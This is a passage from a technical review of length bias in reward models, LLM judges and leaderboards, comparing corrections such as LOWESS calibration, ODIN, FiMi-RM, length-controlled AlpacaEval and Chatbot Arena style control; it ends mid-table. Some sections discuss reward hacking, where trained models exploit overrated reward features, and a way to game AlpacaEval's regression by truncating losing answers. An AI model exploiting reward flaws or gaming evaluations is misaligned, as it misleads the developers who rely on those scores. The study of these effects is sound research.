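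These averages come from different questions, so some of the gap may reflect which questions received short answers. If the same pattern held among answers to a single question, the correction would need one slope for short answers and another for long ones. The pivot would then matter again, as the length at which the slope changes.

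## What have tests of length correction in reward models shown?

Most length corrections tested on reward models try to make reward independent of length. This is the easiest target to use because it requires no trusted labels showing how much reward should depend on length. The corrections removed much of the correlation between length and reward, and models trained with the corrected rewards were often better. It is less clear whether corrected reward models fairly compare long and short answers to the same question.

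### Subtracting a smoothed curve

The closest relative of the 1996 method is the calibration that Huang and colleagues published in 2024. They draw a curve of average reward against length, much as the Cornell group drew a retrieval curve, and subtract it from the rewards. In place of relevance judgments they use the assumption behind a flat target. For the true quality $r^*$ and any two lengths $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$, it is

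$$\mathbb{E}\big[r^*(x_1)-r^*(x_2)\;\big|\;|x_1|=\ell_1,\ |x_2|=\ell_2\big]=0$$

The corrected difference between two responses is

$$r(x_1)-r(x_2)-\big(\hat r(|x_1|)-\hat r(|x_2|)\big)$$

where $\hat r(\ell)$ is the height of the curve at length $\ell$.

The simplest way to get the curve is to average the rewards of all responses within a fixed distance in length. A large distance blurs the curve, and a small one leaves too few responses to average. Huang and colleagues therefore prefer LOWESS, a standard way of smoothing a scatterplot:

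1. For each response, take a set fraction of all the responses, choosing those closest to it in length.
2. Give each of these a weight of $(1-(d/d_{\max})^3)^3$, where $d$ is its distance in length and $d_{\max}$ is the distance of the farthest one. A response halfway to the edge gets 0.67, and one nine tenths of the way gets 0.02.
3. Fit a straight line of reward against length to the weighted responses, and read off its height at the length of the original response.
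4. Repeat the fit a few times, with less weight for responses whose rewards lie far from the curve.
5. Subtract the curve from the rewards.

Although each line is straight, the heights of the lines together can follow a curve. The method needs no retraining, and correcting 300,000 responses takes 30 seconds on one processor.

The main test used 33 reward models on RewardBench, an earlier version of RewardBench 2, with 2,985 pairs of responses. This is the average size of the correlation between length and reward, ignoring its sign:

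| Correction | Mean absolute correlation |
|---|---|
| None | 0.293 |
| Penalty of 0.001 points per character | 0.209 |
| Average over nearby lengths | 0.039 |
| LOWESS | 0.023 |
| Penalty, then LOWESS | 0.023 |

The correlation fell to 0.023 partly because the researchers measured it on the same responses they had used to fit the curve. Accuracy is a better test. LOWESS alone raised the RewardBench score by 2.93 points on average, and the penalty followed by LOWESS raised it by 3.11. No single model lost more than about one point. Averaging over nearby lengths was riskier. In a separate test on chat models used as reward models, it cut the score of Qwen1.5-72B-Chat from 71.5 to 49.9.

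The penalty should have made no difference. If every reward falls by 0.001 points per character, each straight line that LOWESS fits falls by the same amount, so subtracting the curve cancels the penalty exactly. The gap between the two variants' scores, 2.93 and 3.11, probably comes from some detail of the implementation.

RewardBench also favors short responses. Always picking the shorter response is right 60% of the time overall, and 90% of the time in a category of difficult chat questions. A correction can therefore gain accuracy just by lowering the scores of long responses. When Huang and colleagues multiplied the curve by a constant before subtracting it, the best constant was 1.4, so the flat target wasn't the best one even on this benchmark.

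A more serious weakness is that the curve is fitted to the responses to all prompts together, so it can mislead in the same way as a pooled correlation. The AllenAI model that Fein and colleagues tested penalized verbose solutions even though the pooled correlation between length and score was positive, so LOWESS would probably lower the model's scores for long answers even further.

### Training on the corrected rewards

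Huang and colleagues also used their rewards to train language models. For each of about 60,000 prompts, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B each generated five responses, and they used a reward model to pick the best and worst. These pairs were the data for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a reinforcement learning stage.

The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline and a regression removes the estimated effect of length. Lengths are in characters:

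| Language model and reward model | Win rate, original rewards | Win rate, LOWESS | Length, original rewards | Length, LOWESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, FsfairX | 41.8% | 51.4% | 2,404 | 1,867 |
| Llama 3 8B, GRM | 41.0% | 50.5% | 2,438 | 1,858 |
| Gemma 2 9B, FsfairX | 62.8% | 69.5% | 2,365 | 1,798 |
| Gemma 2 9B, GRM | 63.2% | 70.5% | 2,106 | 1,780 |

The gains are large, and subtracting only part of the curve gave results between those of no correction and full correction. With 40% of the curve subtracted, the first win rate was 46.4%. Training with the original FsfairX rewards also lowered Gemma's average score on eight benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning from 63.7 to 55.3, and both LOWESS and a fixed penalty made this drop smaller.

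These results are all from 2024, when most leading reward models favored long answers. Since then, other researchers have built the correction into reward model training, and Fein and colleagues have removed a verbosity direction from inside a reward model. A 2026 study has also tested LOWESS calibration again.

### Why a fixed penalty carries over poorly

A fixed penalty subtracts $\alpha|x|$ from each reward, with the same $\alpha$ for every reward model. The slope that removes a linear relation between reward and length is

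$$\frac{\text{cov}(r,L)}{\text{var}(L)}=\rho\,\frac{\sigma_r}{\sigma_L}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between reward and length, and $\sigma_r$ and $\sigma_L$ are their standard deviations. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.3 and lengths have a standard deviation of 400 characters. If rewards have a standard deviation of 2, the right penalty is 0.0015 points per character. If they have a standard deviation of 0.2, it is 0.00015. A penalty of 0.001 is too weak for the first model and almost seven times too strong for the second.

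Huang and colleagues saw this effect when they used reward models to rank chatbots. They asked five language models for normal, detailed and concise answers, and measured how much the win rates varied with the instruction. With the fixed penalty, this variation ranged from 12.1% to 37.8% across eight reward models. It was highest for Eurus-RM-7b, the model on which the penalty had no effect. With LOWESS, the variation ranged from 9.0% to 11.8%.

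The penalty also depends on how much the responses differ in length. About 60% of the pairs in RewardBench differ by less than 600 characters, compared with fewer than 40% in AlpacaEval. The same $\alpha$ therefore changes more decisions on AlpacaEval.

Prasann Singhal and colleagues scaled their penalty by the standard deviation of the reward. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, point out that this isn't enough, because the right slope also depends on the covariance between reward and length. During reinforcement learning, the covariance changes with the language model's responses, so a slope that was right at the start may be wrong later.

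### Regression within each prompt

The length-controlled reward of Matrenok and colleagues handles both the scale of the rewards and the differences between prompts:

$$r'=r-k\,\frac{L-\mu_L}{\sigma_L}\,\sigma_r$$

Here $\mu_L$ and $\sigma_L$ are the average and standard deviation of the lengths of the reference model's responses to the prompt, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of their rewards, and $k$ is the fitted slope. $\mu_L$ acts as the pivot. Suppose $k$ is 0.3, the reference responses average 200 tokens with a standard deviation of 50, and their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02. A 300-token response is two standard deviations above average, so it loses 0.3 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.012 points.

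The correction can change which training method looks best. The paper's own method, QRPO, trains a language model on reward scores instead of preference pairs. In one experiment with Llama 8B, QRPO had an average reward of 0.1972 before the correction, and its main competitor, a DPO variant called SimPO, had 0.1976. After the correction, QRPO was ahead, with 0.2005 against 0.1975.

Matrenok and colleagues fitted a separate $k$ for each trained language model, which is a problem for this comparison. The reward model was the same throughout, so differences in $k$ may partly reflect how quality varies with length in each model's answers. If one model's longer answers are better, the correction removes that advantage. The researchers used the corrected reward only to choose between saved versions of a model and to report results, so their experiments don't show how training on it would affect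 a model.

### Dividing by the logarithm of length

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, tried a correction that looks more like the search formula. While training a reward model for text and images on about 200,000 preference pairs, they replaced each reward with

$$\frac{r}{\log(\text{length}+1)}$$

This correction is mild, since increasing the length from 100 to 1,000 units raises the divisor by only 50%. It did not improve accuracy, and the final model does not use it.

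One likely reason is that the preference labels stayed the same. If annotators tended to choose longer responses, the reward model can cancel the division by learning larger raw rewards for long responses. The division also favors long responses when rewards are negative. However, the test measured benchmark accuracy, not length bias, so it can't rule out that the bias shrank while accuracy stayed the same.

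### Separate scores for quality and length

*ODIN* tries to split the two influences during training. The reward model gives two scores, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length, and their sum has to predict the preference labels. Training also minimizes

$$\big|\rho(r^Q,L)\big|-\rho(r^L,L)$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation with length within a batch of responses. This pushes the length score to follow length and the quality score to ignore it. A third term keeps the two scores from relying on the same direction in the model's internal representation. After training, developers discard the length score. The hope is that it has absorbed whatever preference for length the labels contain.

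Chen and colleagues tested this on conversations from the OpenAssistant dataset, where annotators preferred the longer response in 66% of the test pairs. The rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.422 to 0.008, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%.

ODIN reduced the length bias but didn't remove it. The ordinary reward model was right in 86.8% of the pairs where annotators preferred the longer response and 39.3% of those where they preferred the shorter one, compared with 82.4% and 45.4% for ODIN. These figures imply that the ordinary model picked the longer response about 78% of the time and ODIN about 73%, while annotators picked it 66% of the time. The near-zero correlation doesn't reveal this because each batch mixes responses to different prompts.

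Language models trained with ODIN still did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model. The researchers compared them at equal lengths so that a judge's own preference for length couldn't decide the result. With GPT-4 as the judge, ODIN was ahead at all average lengths of 210 tokens or more, even though training with the ordinary reward model included a length penalty and a search for good settings that used more compute. In a study with only 60 prompts per comparison, eight college students also preferred the ODIN models' answers at each of three matched lengths.

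### Fitting the curve during training

*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) combines a learned curve with retraining. Its method, FiMi-RM, has three stages:

1. Train an ordinary reward model, including whatever length bias it picks up.
2. Train a small network that sees only the length of a response and has to produce scores that correlate with the rewards as strongly as possible.
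3. Continue training the reward model on the preference labels, with a penalty for any correlation between its rewards and the small network's scores. The two take turns, eight steps each, so the small network can find any length pattern that remains.

The researchers used 30,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. In the table, the third column follows from the first two and from the fact that annotators preferred the longer response in 58% of the pairs. The last column is the length-controlled win rate after best-of-n selection from eight responses, against the language model before selection:

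| Reward model, based on Qwen2.5-7B | Right when the longer response is better | Right when the shorter response is better | Picks the longer response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | about 65% | 68.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | about 63% | 69.2% |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | about 63% | 71.4% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | about 57% | 72.6% |

FiMi-RM picks the longer response almost exactly as often as the annotators did. With Gemma 2 9B as the base, it picked the longer response about 54% of the time, compared with 69% for the ordinary model, and the win rate rose from 62.9% to 66.7%. Overall accuracy hardly changed. Matching the annotators is a success only if they were right about length, which the preference labels can't show. According to the paper, the correct correlation with length is probably not zero, because people often have good reason to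 rate a thorough explanation above a brief one.

The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped slightly. A single penalty per token would be too weak for the shortest responses or too strong for the rest. But most responses in this dataset are short, so the bend may not apply to modern answers of thousands of tokens.

The paper's experiments don't include LOWESS, which can also fit a curve, so it isn't clear whether the gain over ODIN and the fixed penalty comes from the shape of the curve or from the alternating training.

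### Dividing a log-probability by length

Some variants of DPO also use the name "length normalization", but they correct a different quantity. DPO has no separate reward model. Its implicit reward for a response $y$ is

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so it can grow with length for purely arithmetical reasons. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.01. A 10,000-token response then has a total of 100 and a 5,000-token response a total of 50, before multiplying by $\beta$. The gap of 50 reflects nothing but length.

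Length-normalized DPO divides the sum by the number of tokens, which gives 0.01 for both responses. SimPO does the same without the frozen copy:

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi(y\mid x)$$

Dividing by length works here because the log-ratio has a natural zero, which means that training has not changed the response's probability. In this respect, the log-ratio is more like a word count than a reward score.

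Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026), in *Limite 1B*, applied length-normalized DPO to a small mathematics model whose solutions can run to tens of thousands of tokens. With a limit of about 64,000 tokens per solution, scores rose on three benchmarks and fell on four after this stage. They did not report results for the same stage with ordinary DPO, so we can't tell from these scores whether dividing by length helped.

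Neither variant changes the preference labels. If annotators chose longer responses too often, the language model still learns that preference. Li, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model*, report these average answer lengths and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Starting model | Length, DPO | Length, SimPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, SimPO |
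|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base | 1,477 | 1,803 | 15.1% | 17.7% |
| Mistral 7B, instruct | 1,808 | 2,350 | 26.8% | 29.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 1,585 | 1,818 | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruct | 1,883 | 1,788 | 40.3% | 43.9% |

SimPO had the higher win rate in all four cases, but its answers were longer in three of them. In the Llama experiment by Matrenok and colleagues, SimPO produced shorter answers than DPO, but its implicit reward rose just as steeply with length. This trend was much weaker for QRPO and REBEL, two methods that trained on the reward model's scores. The researchers suspect that turning scores into simple preferences loses the length correction built into their reward model, ArmoRM.

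### The corrections compared

None of these methods uses a measured target curve. The tests also differ in their reward models, prompts and judges, so the methods can't be ranked by the size of their gains.

| Technique | Retrieval counterpart | Data needed | Assumed target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOWESS curve, from Huang and colleagues | Retrieval curve, with a flat line in place of the relevance curve | A few hundred scored responses | Flat across all prompts | RewardBench up 2.93 points on average; win rates up 7 to 10 points after DPO |
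| Fixed penalty per character or token | Robertson and Walker's term added to the total score | None, apart from choosing the constant | Depends on the constant | Helps many models, but can be far too weak or too strong |
| Regression within prompts, from Matrenok and colleagues | Pivot at the average length, with a fitted slope | Several scored responses to each prompt | Flat within each prompt | Changed the order of two close training methods; not used as a training signal |
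| Division by log length, from Zhang and colleagues | Division by a normalization factor | Preference labels and retraining | None stated | No gain in accuracy |
| Two scores, from *ODIN* | No close counterpart | Preference labels and retraining | No correlation across a batch | Correlation near zero, but still picks the longer response more often than annotators |
| Learned curve, FiMi-RM | A length function learned from data | Preference labels and retraining | No correlation with the learned curve | Win rates up about 4 points in best-of-n selection |
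| Length-normalized DPO and SimPO | Dividing word counts by document length | Preference labels | None; corrects a sum over tokens | SimPO has higher win rates than DPO, but not consistently shorter answers |

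## Which length corrections work for LLM judges and leaderboards?

A length correction for a reward model changes each response's score. LLM judges often return only a choice between two responses, so there is no score to change. Benchmarks combine many such choices into a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, and developers can correct that instead.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

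*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi et al., 2024) develops a length correction for a benchmark of 805 instructions. For each instruction, GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities.

The researchers wanted to know what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. They fitted this regression to the judge's verdicts:

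$$P(m\text{ wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta_m-\theta_b+\phi_m\tanh\Big(\frac{L_m-L_b}{s}\Big)+(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first part, $\theta_m-\theta_b$, is the general strength of model $m$ compared with the baseline $b$. The last part allows for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$. In the length term, $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_m$ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. Because $\tanh$ levels off at −1 and 1, increasing an already large difference in length has little further effect.

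After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length difference to zero, which removes the length term, and averaged the predicted probabilities over the instructions. They estimated the difficulties $\gamma_x$ once from all models together and fitted the other parameters separately for each model, so adding a model to the leaderboard doesn't change earlier results.

### From a raw win rate to a length-controlled one

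In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus had a raw win rate of 29.0% on AlpacaEval. Its answers averaged 1,388 characters, and the baseline's averaged 2,049. For simplicity, this example leaves out the instruction term and treats each answer as having its model's average length. It also uses two invented values that reproduce the published result, 950 characters for $s$ and 0.84 for $\phi_m$.

1. Convert the raw win rate to log-odds, the scale inside $\sigma$: $\ln(0.29/0.71)=-0.90$.
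2. Compute the length term. The difference is −661 characters, or −0.70 standard deviations. Since $\tanh(-0.70)$ is −0.60, the term is 0.84 × −0.60 = −0.51.
3. Subtract the length term: −0.90 + 0.51 = −0.39.
4. Convert back to a win rate: $\sigma(-0.39)=40.4\%$.

Claude's answers were shorter than the baseline's, so the correction raised its win rate by 11.4 points. A Mistral-based model from Snorkel, whose answers averaged 2,616 characters, lost 4.9 points.

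### The baseline answer as the pivot

If an answer is as long as the baseline's answer to the same instruction, the length term is zero and the correction changes nothing. The pivot for each instruction is therefore the length of the baseline's answer. In the 1996 search-engine method, the pivot was the length at which the retrieval curve crossed the relevance curve. AlpacaEval's pivot is a convention, because it depends only on how much GPT-4 Turbo wrote.

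The choice of reference length can change the ranking. A pivot cancels out when every response has the same slope, but the length coefficient $\phi_m$ differs between models. Suppose models A and B have length coefficients of 0.2 and 0.8 and length-controlled log-odds of 0 and 0.1, so B ranks higher. At a shorter length, where the $\tanh$ part is −0.5 instead of 0, their log-odds fall by 0.1 and 0.4, to −0.1 and −0.3, and A ranks higher.

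### How well it worked in 2024

Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Controlling for length raised the rank correlation from 0.94 to 0.98. The improvement could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and Arena's voters may also favor longer answers.

The researchers also told models to answer either as concisely as possible or with as much detail as possible. These are some of the win rates:

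| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Detailed: raw | Detailed: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

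The variation between prompts fell from about 25% to 10% of the average win rate. Mixtral's win rate became almost independent of the prompt. For the older GPT-4, the win-rate gap between concise and detailed answers narrowed only from 13.8 to 12.2 points, so much of its relative improvement came from a higher average win rate.

A simpler correction, which divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference, did almost as well as the regression, with a correlation of 0.96 with Arena. Search engines similarly divide by a normalization factor. Division is safer for win rates than for rewards because a win rate has a natural zero. But after division, two opponents' win rates against each other may not add up to 100%, as they do with the regression.

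A developer could game the regression by cutting an answer to a few characters whenever it would lose anyway. The model would then lose only when its answers were short, and the regression would attribute the losses to length. In a test with GPT-4's answers, this turned a raw win rate of 3.7% into a length-controlled rate of 25.9%. A penalty on large values of $\phi_m$ reduced it to 12.2%, which is still far too high.

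In 2024, Huang and colleagues used length-controlled win rates to compare training methods, and the 2025 tests of FiMi-RM did the same after best-of-n selection. However, the 0.98 correlation comes from a GPT-4 judge and models from 2024 or earlier, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would rank current models.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Human votes can contain length bias too. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) presents a correction for Chatbot Arena, which the research group ran at the time. Arena already used the Bradley-Terry model to turn votes into a strength $\beta$ for each model, and LMSYS added style terms to it. With length alone, the regression is

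$$P(A\text{ wins})=\sigma\big(\beta_A-\beta_B+\gamma z\big),\qquad z=\text{normalize}\left(\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}\right)$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of the two answers in tokens. "Normalize" means rescaling the feature so that its coefficient is comparable with those of other features. The full version has similar terms for headers, bold text and lists. The leaderboard ranks models by $\beta$, so it leaves out whatever the regression attributes to style.

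All models share one $\gamma$, whereas AlpacaEval has a separate $\phi_m$ for each model. In the full version, the coefficient was 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each of the three formatting features. If the rescaling gives $z$ a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, a length advantage of one standard deviation raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong one from 50% to 56%.

The correction changed some positions considerably:

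| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Formatting controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The effects of length and formatting overlap. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, probably because answers with more lists also tend to be longer.

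Arena still uses style control. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena switched its search leaderboard to ordinary Bradley-Terry scores in August 2025 because style had different effects there, which implies that style control remained the default elsewhere, at least for text. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* announced the public release of the ranking code, which includes an extension for the style-controlled leaderboards, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still pointed to that code in April 2026. Later in 2026, a user reported in *Text style control is out of sync* that a Gemini model was missing from the published style-controlled text rankings, and a maintainer updated them.

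The same regression can correct for other biases. In May 2026, Arena added one term for voters' tendency to favor the answer on the left and another for the advantage a model has when a model from the same company wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

Voters' style preferences don't seem to have changed quickly. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* found fairly stable style coefficients in votes up to July 2025. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard from 2025 that also controls for length, and reports that users strongly prefer certain styles, including certain response lengths.

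### Arena's length term and the 1994 correction

Arena's length term has the same form as the correction that Robertson and Walker added to a document's total score in 1994, which was proportional to $(\bar L-L)/(\bar L+L)$. Both divide a difference in length by the sum of the two lengths, but Arena compares an answer with its opponent instead of with the average document. The sign is reversed because Robertson and Walker subtracted points from long documents, whereas Arena's term estimates how much length helped an answer win.

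This form depends only on the ratio of the two lengths. LMSYS chose it because 500 and 520 tokens are nearly the same length, while 20 and 40 are very different. Before rescaling, the term is about 0.02 for the first pair and 0.33 for the second. AlpacaEval's term treats the two differences alike, since both are 20 tokens. There is also a simple link to logarithms:

$$\frac{L_A-L_B}{L_A+L_B}=\tanh\left(\tfrac12\ln\frac{L_A}{L_B}\right)$$

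For answers of similar length, Arena's term is close to half the difference between the logarithms of their lengths. Measuring length in doublings has nearly the same effect.

Robertson and Walker chose the constant in their 1994 correction by trial, while Arena estimates its coefficient from votes, so the modest gain from the 1994 correction doesn't mean that Arena's is weak. But both corrections use only length, so they treat padding and wider coverage alike.

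Arena's term is also unsuitable for choosing between individual responses. Robertson and Walker's formula gives each document its own correction, but Arena's term is defined only for a pair and can produce a circular ranking. Suppose three responses have lengths of 100, 200 and 400 tokens and rewards of 0, 0.32 and 0.64. If the unscaled length term is subtracted from each difference in reward, the 100-token response beats the 200-token one (0.32 − 0.33 < 0) and the 200-token response beats the 400-token one by the same calculation, but the 400-token response beats the 100-token one (0.64 − 0.60 > 0). Arena avoids this problem by ranking models by $\beta$. For best-of-n selection, a developer should subtract a multiple of the logarithm of length from each reward, which always gives a consistent order.

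### Length-matched reference answers

Another option is to compare answers of similar length from the start. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) does this with AdapAlpaca. GPT-4 wrote five reference answers to each AlpacaEval instruction, one for each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range, for example a 350-word answer with a reference of 200 to 400 words.

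The researchers tested three ways of prompting GPT-4, using both human and GPT-4 judges. The third prompt asked for answers that were detailed, relevant and logical:

| Prompt | Humans, usual reference | GPT-4 judge, usual reference | Length-controlled | Humans, matched reference | GPT-4 judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
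| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With matched references, the judge was within about 1 point of the human win rate for every prompt. Hu and colleagues criticize the length-controlled win rate because it differs by 7 to 24 points from the human win rate with the usual reference. That comparison is somewhat unfair, because length control estimates the win rate at equal lengths. The length-controlled rate differs from the human win rates with matched references by 5.6, 1.9 and 9.5 points, and it still underrates the third prompt considerably.

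Matching answer lengths can also separate real training gains from gains due to length. DPO raised the AlpacaEval win rates of three TÜLU 2 models by 4.7 to 8.3 points, but their AdapAlpaca win rates by only 3.2 to 7.0 points. By this measure, between a sixth and a third of the original gains came from length.

The method needs more reference answers, and its ranges are wide enough to pair a 20-word answer with a 190-word one. It may also fail to penalize padding. If a model stretches a 150-word answer to 900 words, the judge compares it with a reference that GPT-4 may have had to stretch as well. These results come from GPT-4 in 2024, and nobody appears to have published a test of AdapAlpaca with judges from 2025 or 2026. Borisov and colleagues (2026) describe AdapAlpaca only as earlier work. Their benchmark reports excess length as a separate number, so length never affects a quality score.

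### Telling the judge to ignore length

An instruction to ignore length is easy to add to a judge's prompt, and the MT-Bench prompt already contains one, but there is little recent evidence on whether it works. Soumik compared nine strategies in 2026, including step-by-step analysis, scoring criteria and showing the answers in both orders. No strategy systematically reduced the preference for padded answers across all judges, but none consisted of an instruction to ignore length.

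Better prompts can improve a judge's agreement with people without reducing its preference for length. These are agreement rates on ordinary MT-Bench pairs with the minimal prompt and with the most elaborate one:

| Judge | Agreement with people, minimal prompt | Agreement with people, elaborate prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% |

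With the elaborate prompt, all three judges agreed with people more often, but their preferences also shifted toward padded answers on the controlled pairs. These shifts could be chance, since there were only 50 padded pairs, but they don't suggest that better agreement means less length bias. A direct test would run each judge on the same padded and truncated pairs with and without the instruction. A good instruction should reduce the preference for padding without making the judge fail to pick the complete answer in the truncated pairs.

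### Does holding length fixed remove credit for useful detail?

Controlling for length could remove credit for qualities that users want. If a model's answers are longer because they cover more, the regression may attribute their success to length. LMSYS gives the example of a reasoning question, where a step-by-step explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Arena's votes don't come from an experiment that varied length independently of quality, so the regression can't separate the two effects.

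The human judgments from Hu and colleagues support this objection. With the usual reference, detailed answers had a win rate 50.8 points higher than concise ones did when people judged them, and 49.9 points higher when GPT-4 did, so GPT-4 seems to have had little length bias relative to these people. Length control reduced GPT-4's gap to 19.0 points. If the annotators were right, most of the gap it removed reflected better answers.

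Another of their experiments suggests that the judge didn't prefer answers for their length alone. When the researchers pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, the result won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Long answers full of unrelated details also did badly.

The case for length control is that leaderboards compare models, and users can ask any model for more detail. Without the correction, a developer can raise a model's rank just by asking for more detail in the prompt. With it, a model still gets credit for detail it fits into the same number of words. The higher correlation with Arena suggests that length control helped when comparing models. The models that fell furthest in the ranking were open models trained with RLHF, which may have learned to write longer answers without improving as much in quality.

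Both findings can be true. Asking one model for more detail mostly changes how much information it gives, while differences in length between models may come more from how their developers trained them. A length correction can therefore improve a ranking of models and still undervalue detailed answers.

A partial correction would keep some of the credit for length. Suppose trusted labels showed that half of length's effect in the Claude 3 Opus example was deserved. A developer would then subtract half of the length term, which gives log-odds of −0.64 and a win rate of 34.5%, between the raw 29.0% and the fully controlled 40.4%. Neither AlpacaEval nor Arena has measured how much of length's effect is deserved.

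## Does a length correction hold when a model is trained against the score?

The documents in TREC's collections stayed the same whatever formula a search engine used to rank them. On the web, a site's owner could gain visitors by changing a page to suit the formula. In the 1990s many owners used keyword stuffing, repeating popular query words, sometimes in text the same color as the background. A formula that had worked well on newswire could then rank worthless pages first.

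Search engines responded by limiting how much repetition could add to a score and by relying more on evidence outside the page owner's control, such as links from other sites. Spammers then built networks of sites that linked to one another, so the engines also had to detect and demote such pages.

Reinforcement learning creates the same problem much faster. The language model changes after every batch of scored responses, so features that the reward model overrates tend to become more common. A length correction deals with only one of these features, and training can still exploit the others.

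### Why fixed test responses can't settle the question

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that a correction can look perfect on a benchmark and still fail in training. They classify a correction by whether the trained language model's answers improve and whether some other feature, unrelated to quality, shifts. A successful correction improves the answers and leaves other features alone. If another feature shifts and the answers don't improve, the bias has moved to that feature. If the answers get worse and no other feature shifts, the correction was too strong or removed something valuable.

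A benchmark can't distinguish these outcomes because it scores a fixed set of responses, while the effect of training depends on the responses the language model writes. The proof uses a simple artificial case in which the reward is the sum of a response's length, confidence and accuracy, but only accuracy matters. The three are unrelated in the benchmark's responses. The correction subtracts length exactly, so it works perfectly on the benchmark.

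In training, removing length from the reward makes the model's responses shorter. It also changes every feature that goes with length in the model's own responses. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the average of a feature changes by

$$-\frac{\text{its correlation with length}}{\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. These are the results for four starting models with $\beta=1$:

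| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Better answers, with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.5 | −0.25 | Worse answers, and another feature shifts |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Real quality removed |

Every row uses the same reward model, correction and benchmark, so any benchmark score would be the same in every row, even if the benchmark recorded the true quality of each response.

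The proof shows that a benchmark can mislead, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. It also depends on the benchmark's responses differing from the starting model's. If the responses come from the starting model, researchers can estimate the outcome of training by giving more weight to the responses that training would favor. This estimate becomes unreliable when training leads to responses that the starting model rarely writes.

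In practice, a reward model's benchmark accuracy partly predicts how well it serves as an optimization target. Lamparth and colleagues describe an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025) that tested ten reward models of varying quality. The correlation between accuracy and performance as a target was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for reinforcement learning.

Accuracy scores also don't reflect changes in the size of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves all rankings the same, but training behaves as if $\beta$ had doubled, so the model changes less. A length correction usually alters the spread of the rewards, so it can change the result of training even if it barely affects the ranking of responses.

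### What happened when a length penalty was used in training

Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. The reward was the score from Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. They did four runs of 600 steps at each penalty.

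After training, the models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open-ended factual questions from TriviaQA. For TriviaQA, they also stated how likely each answer was to be right:

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
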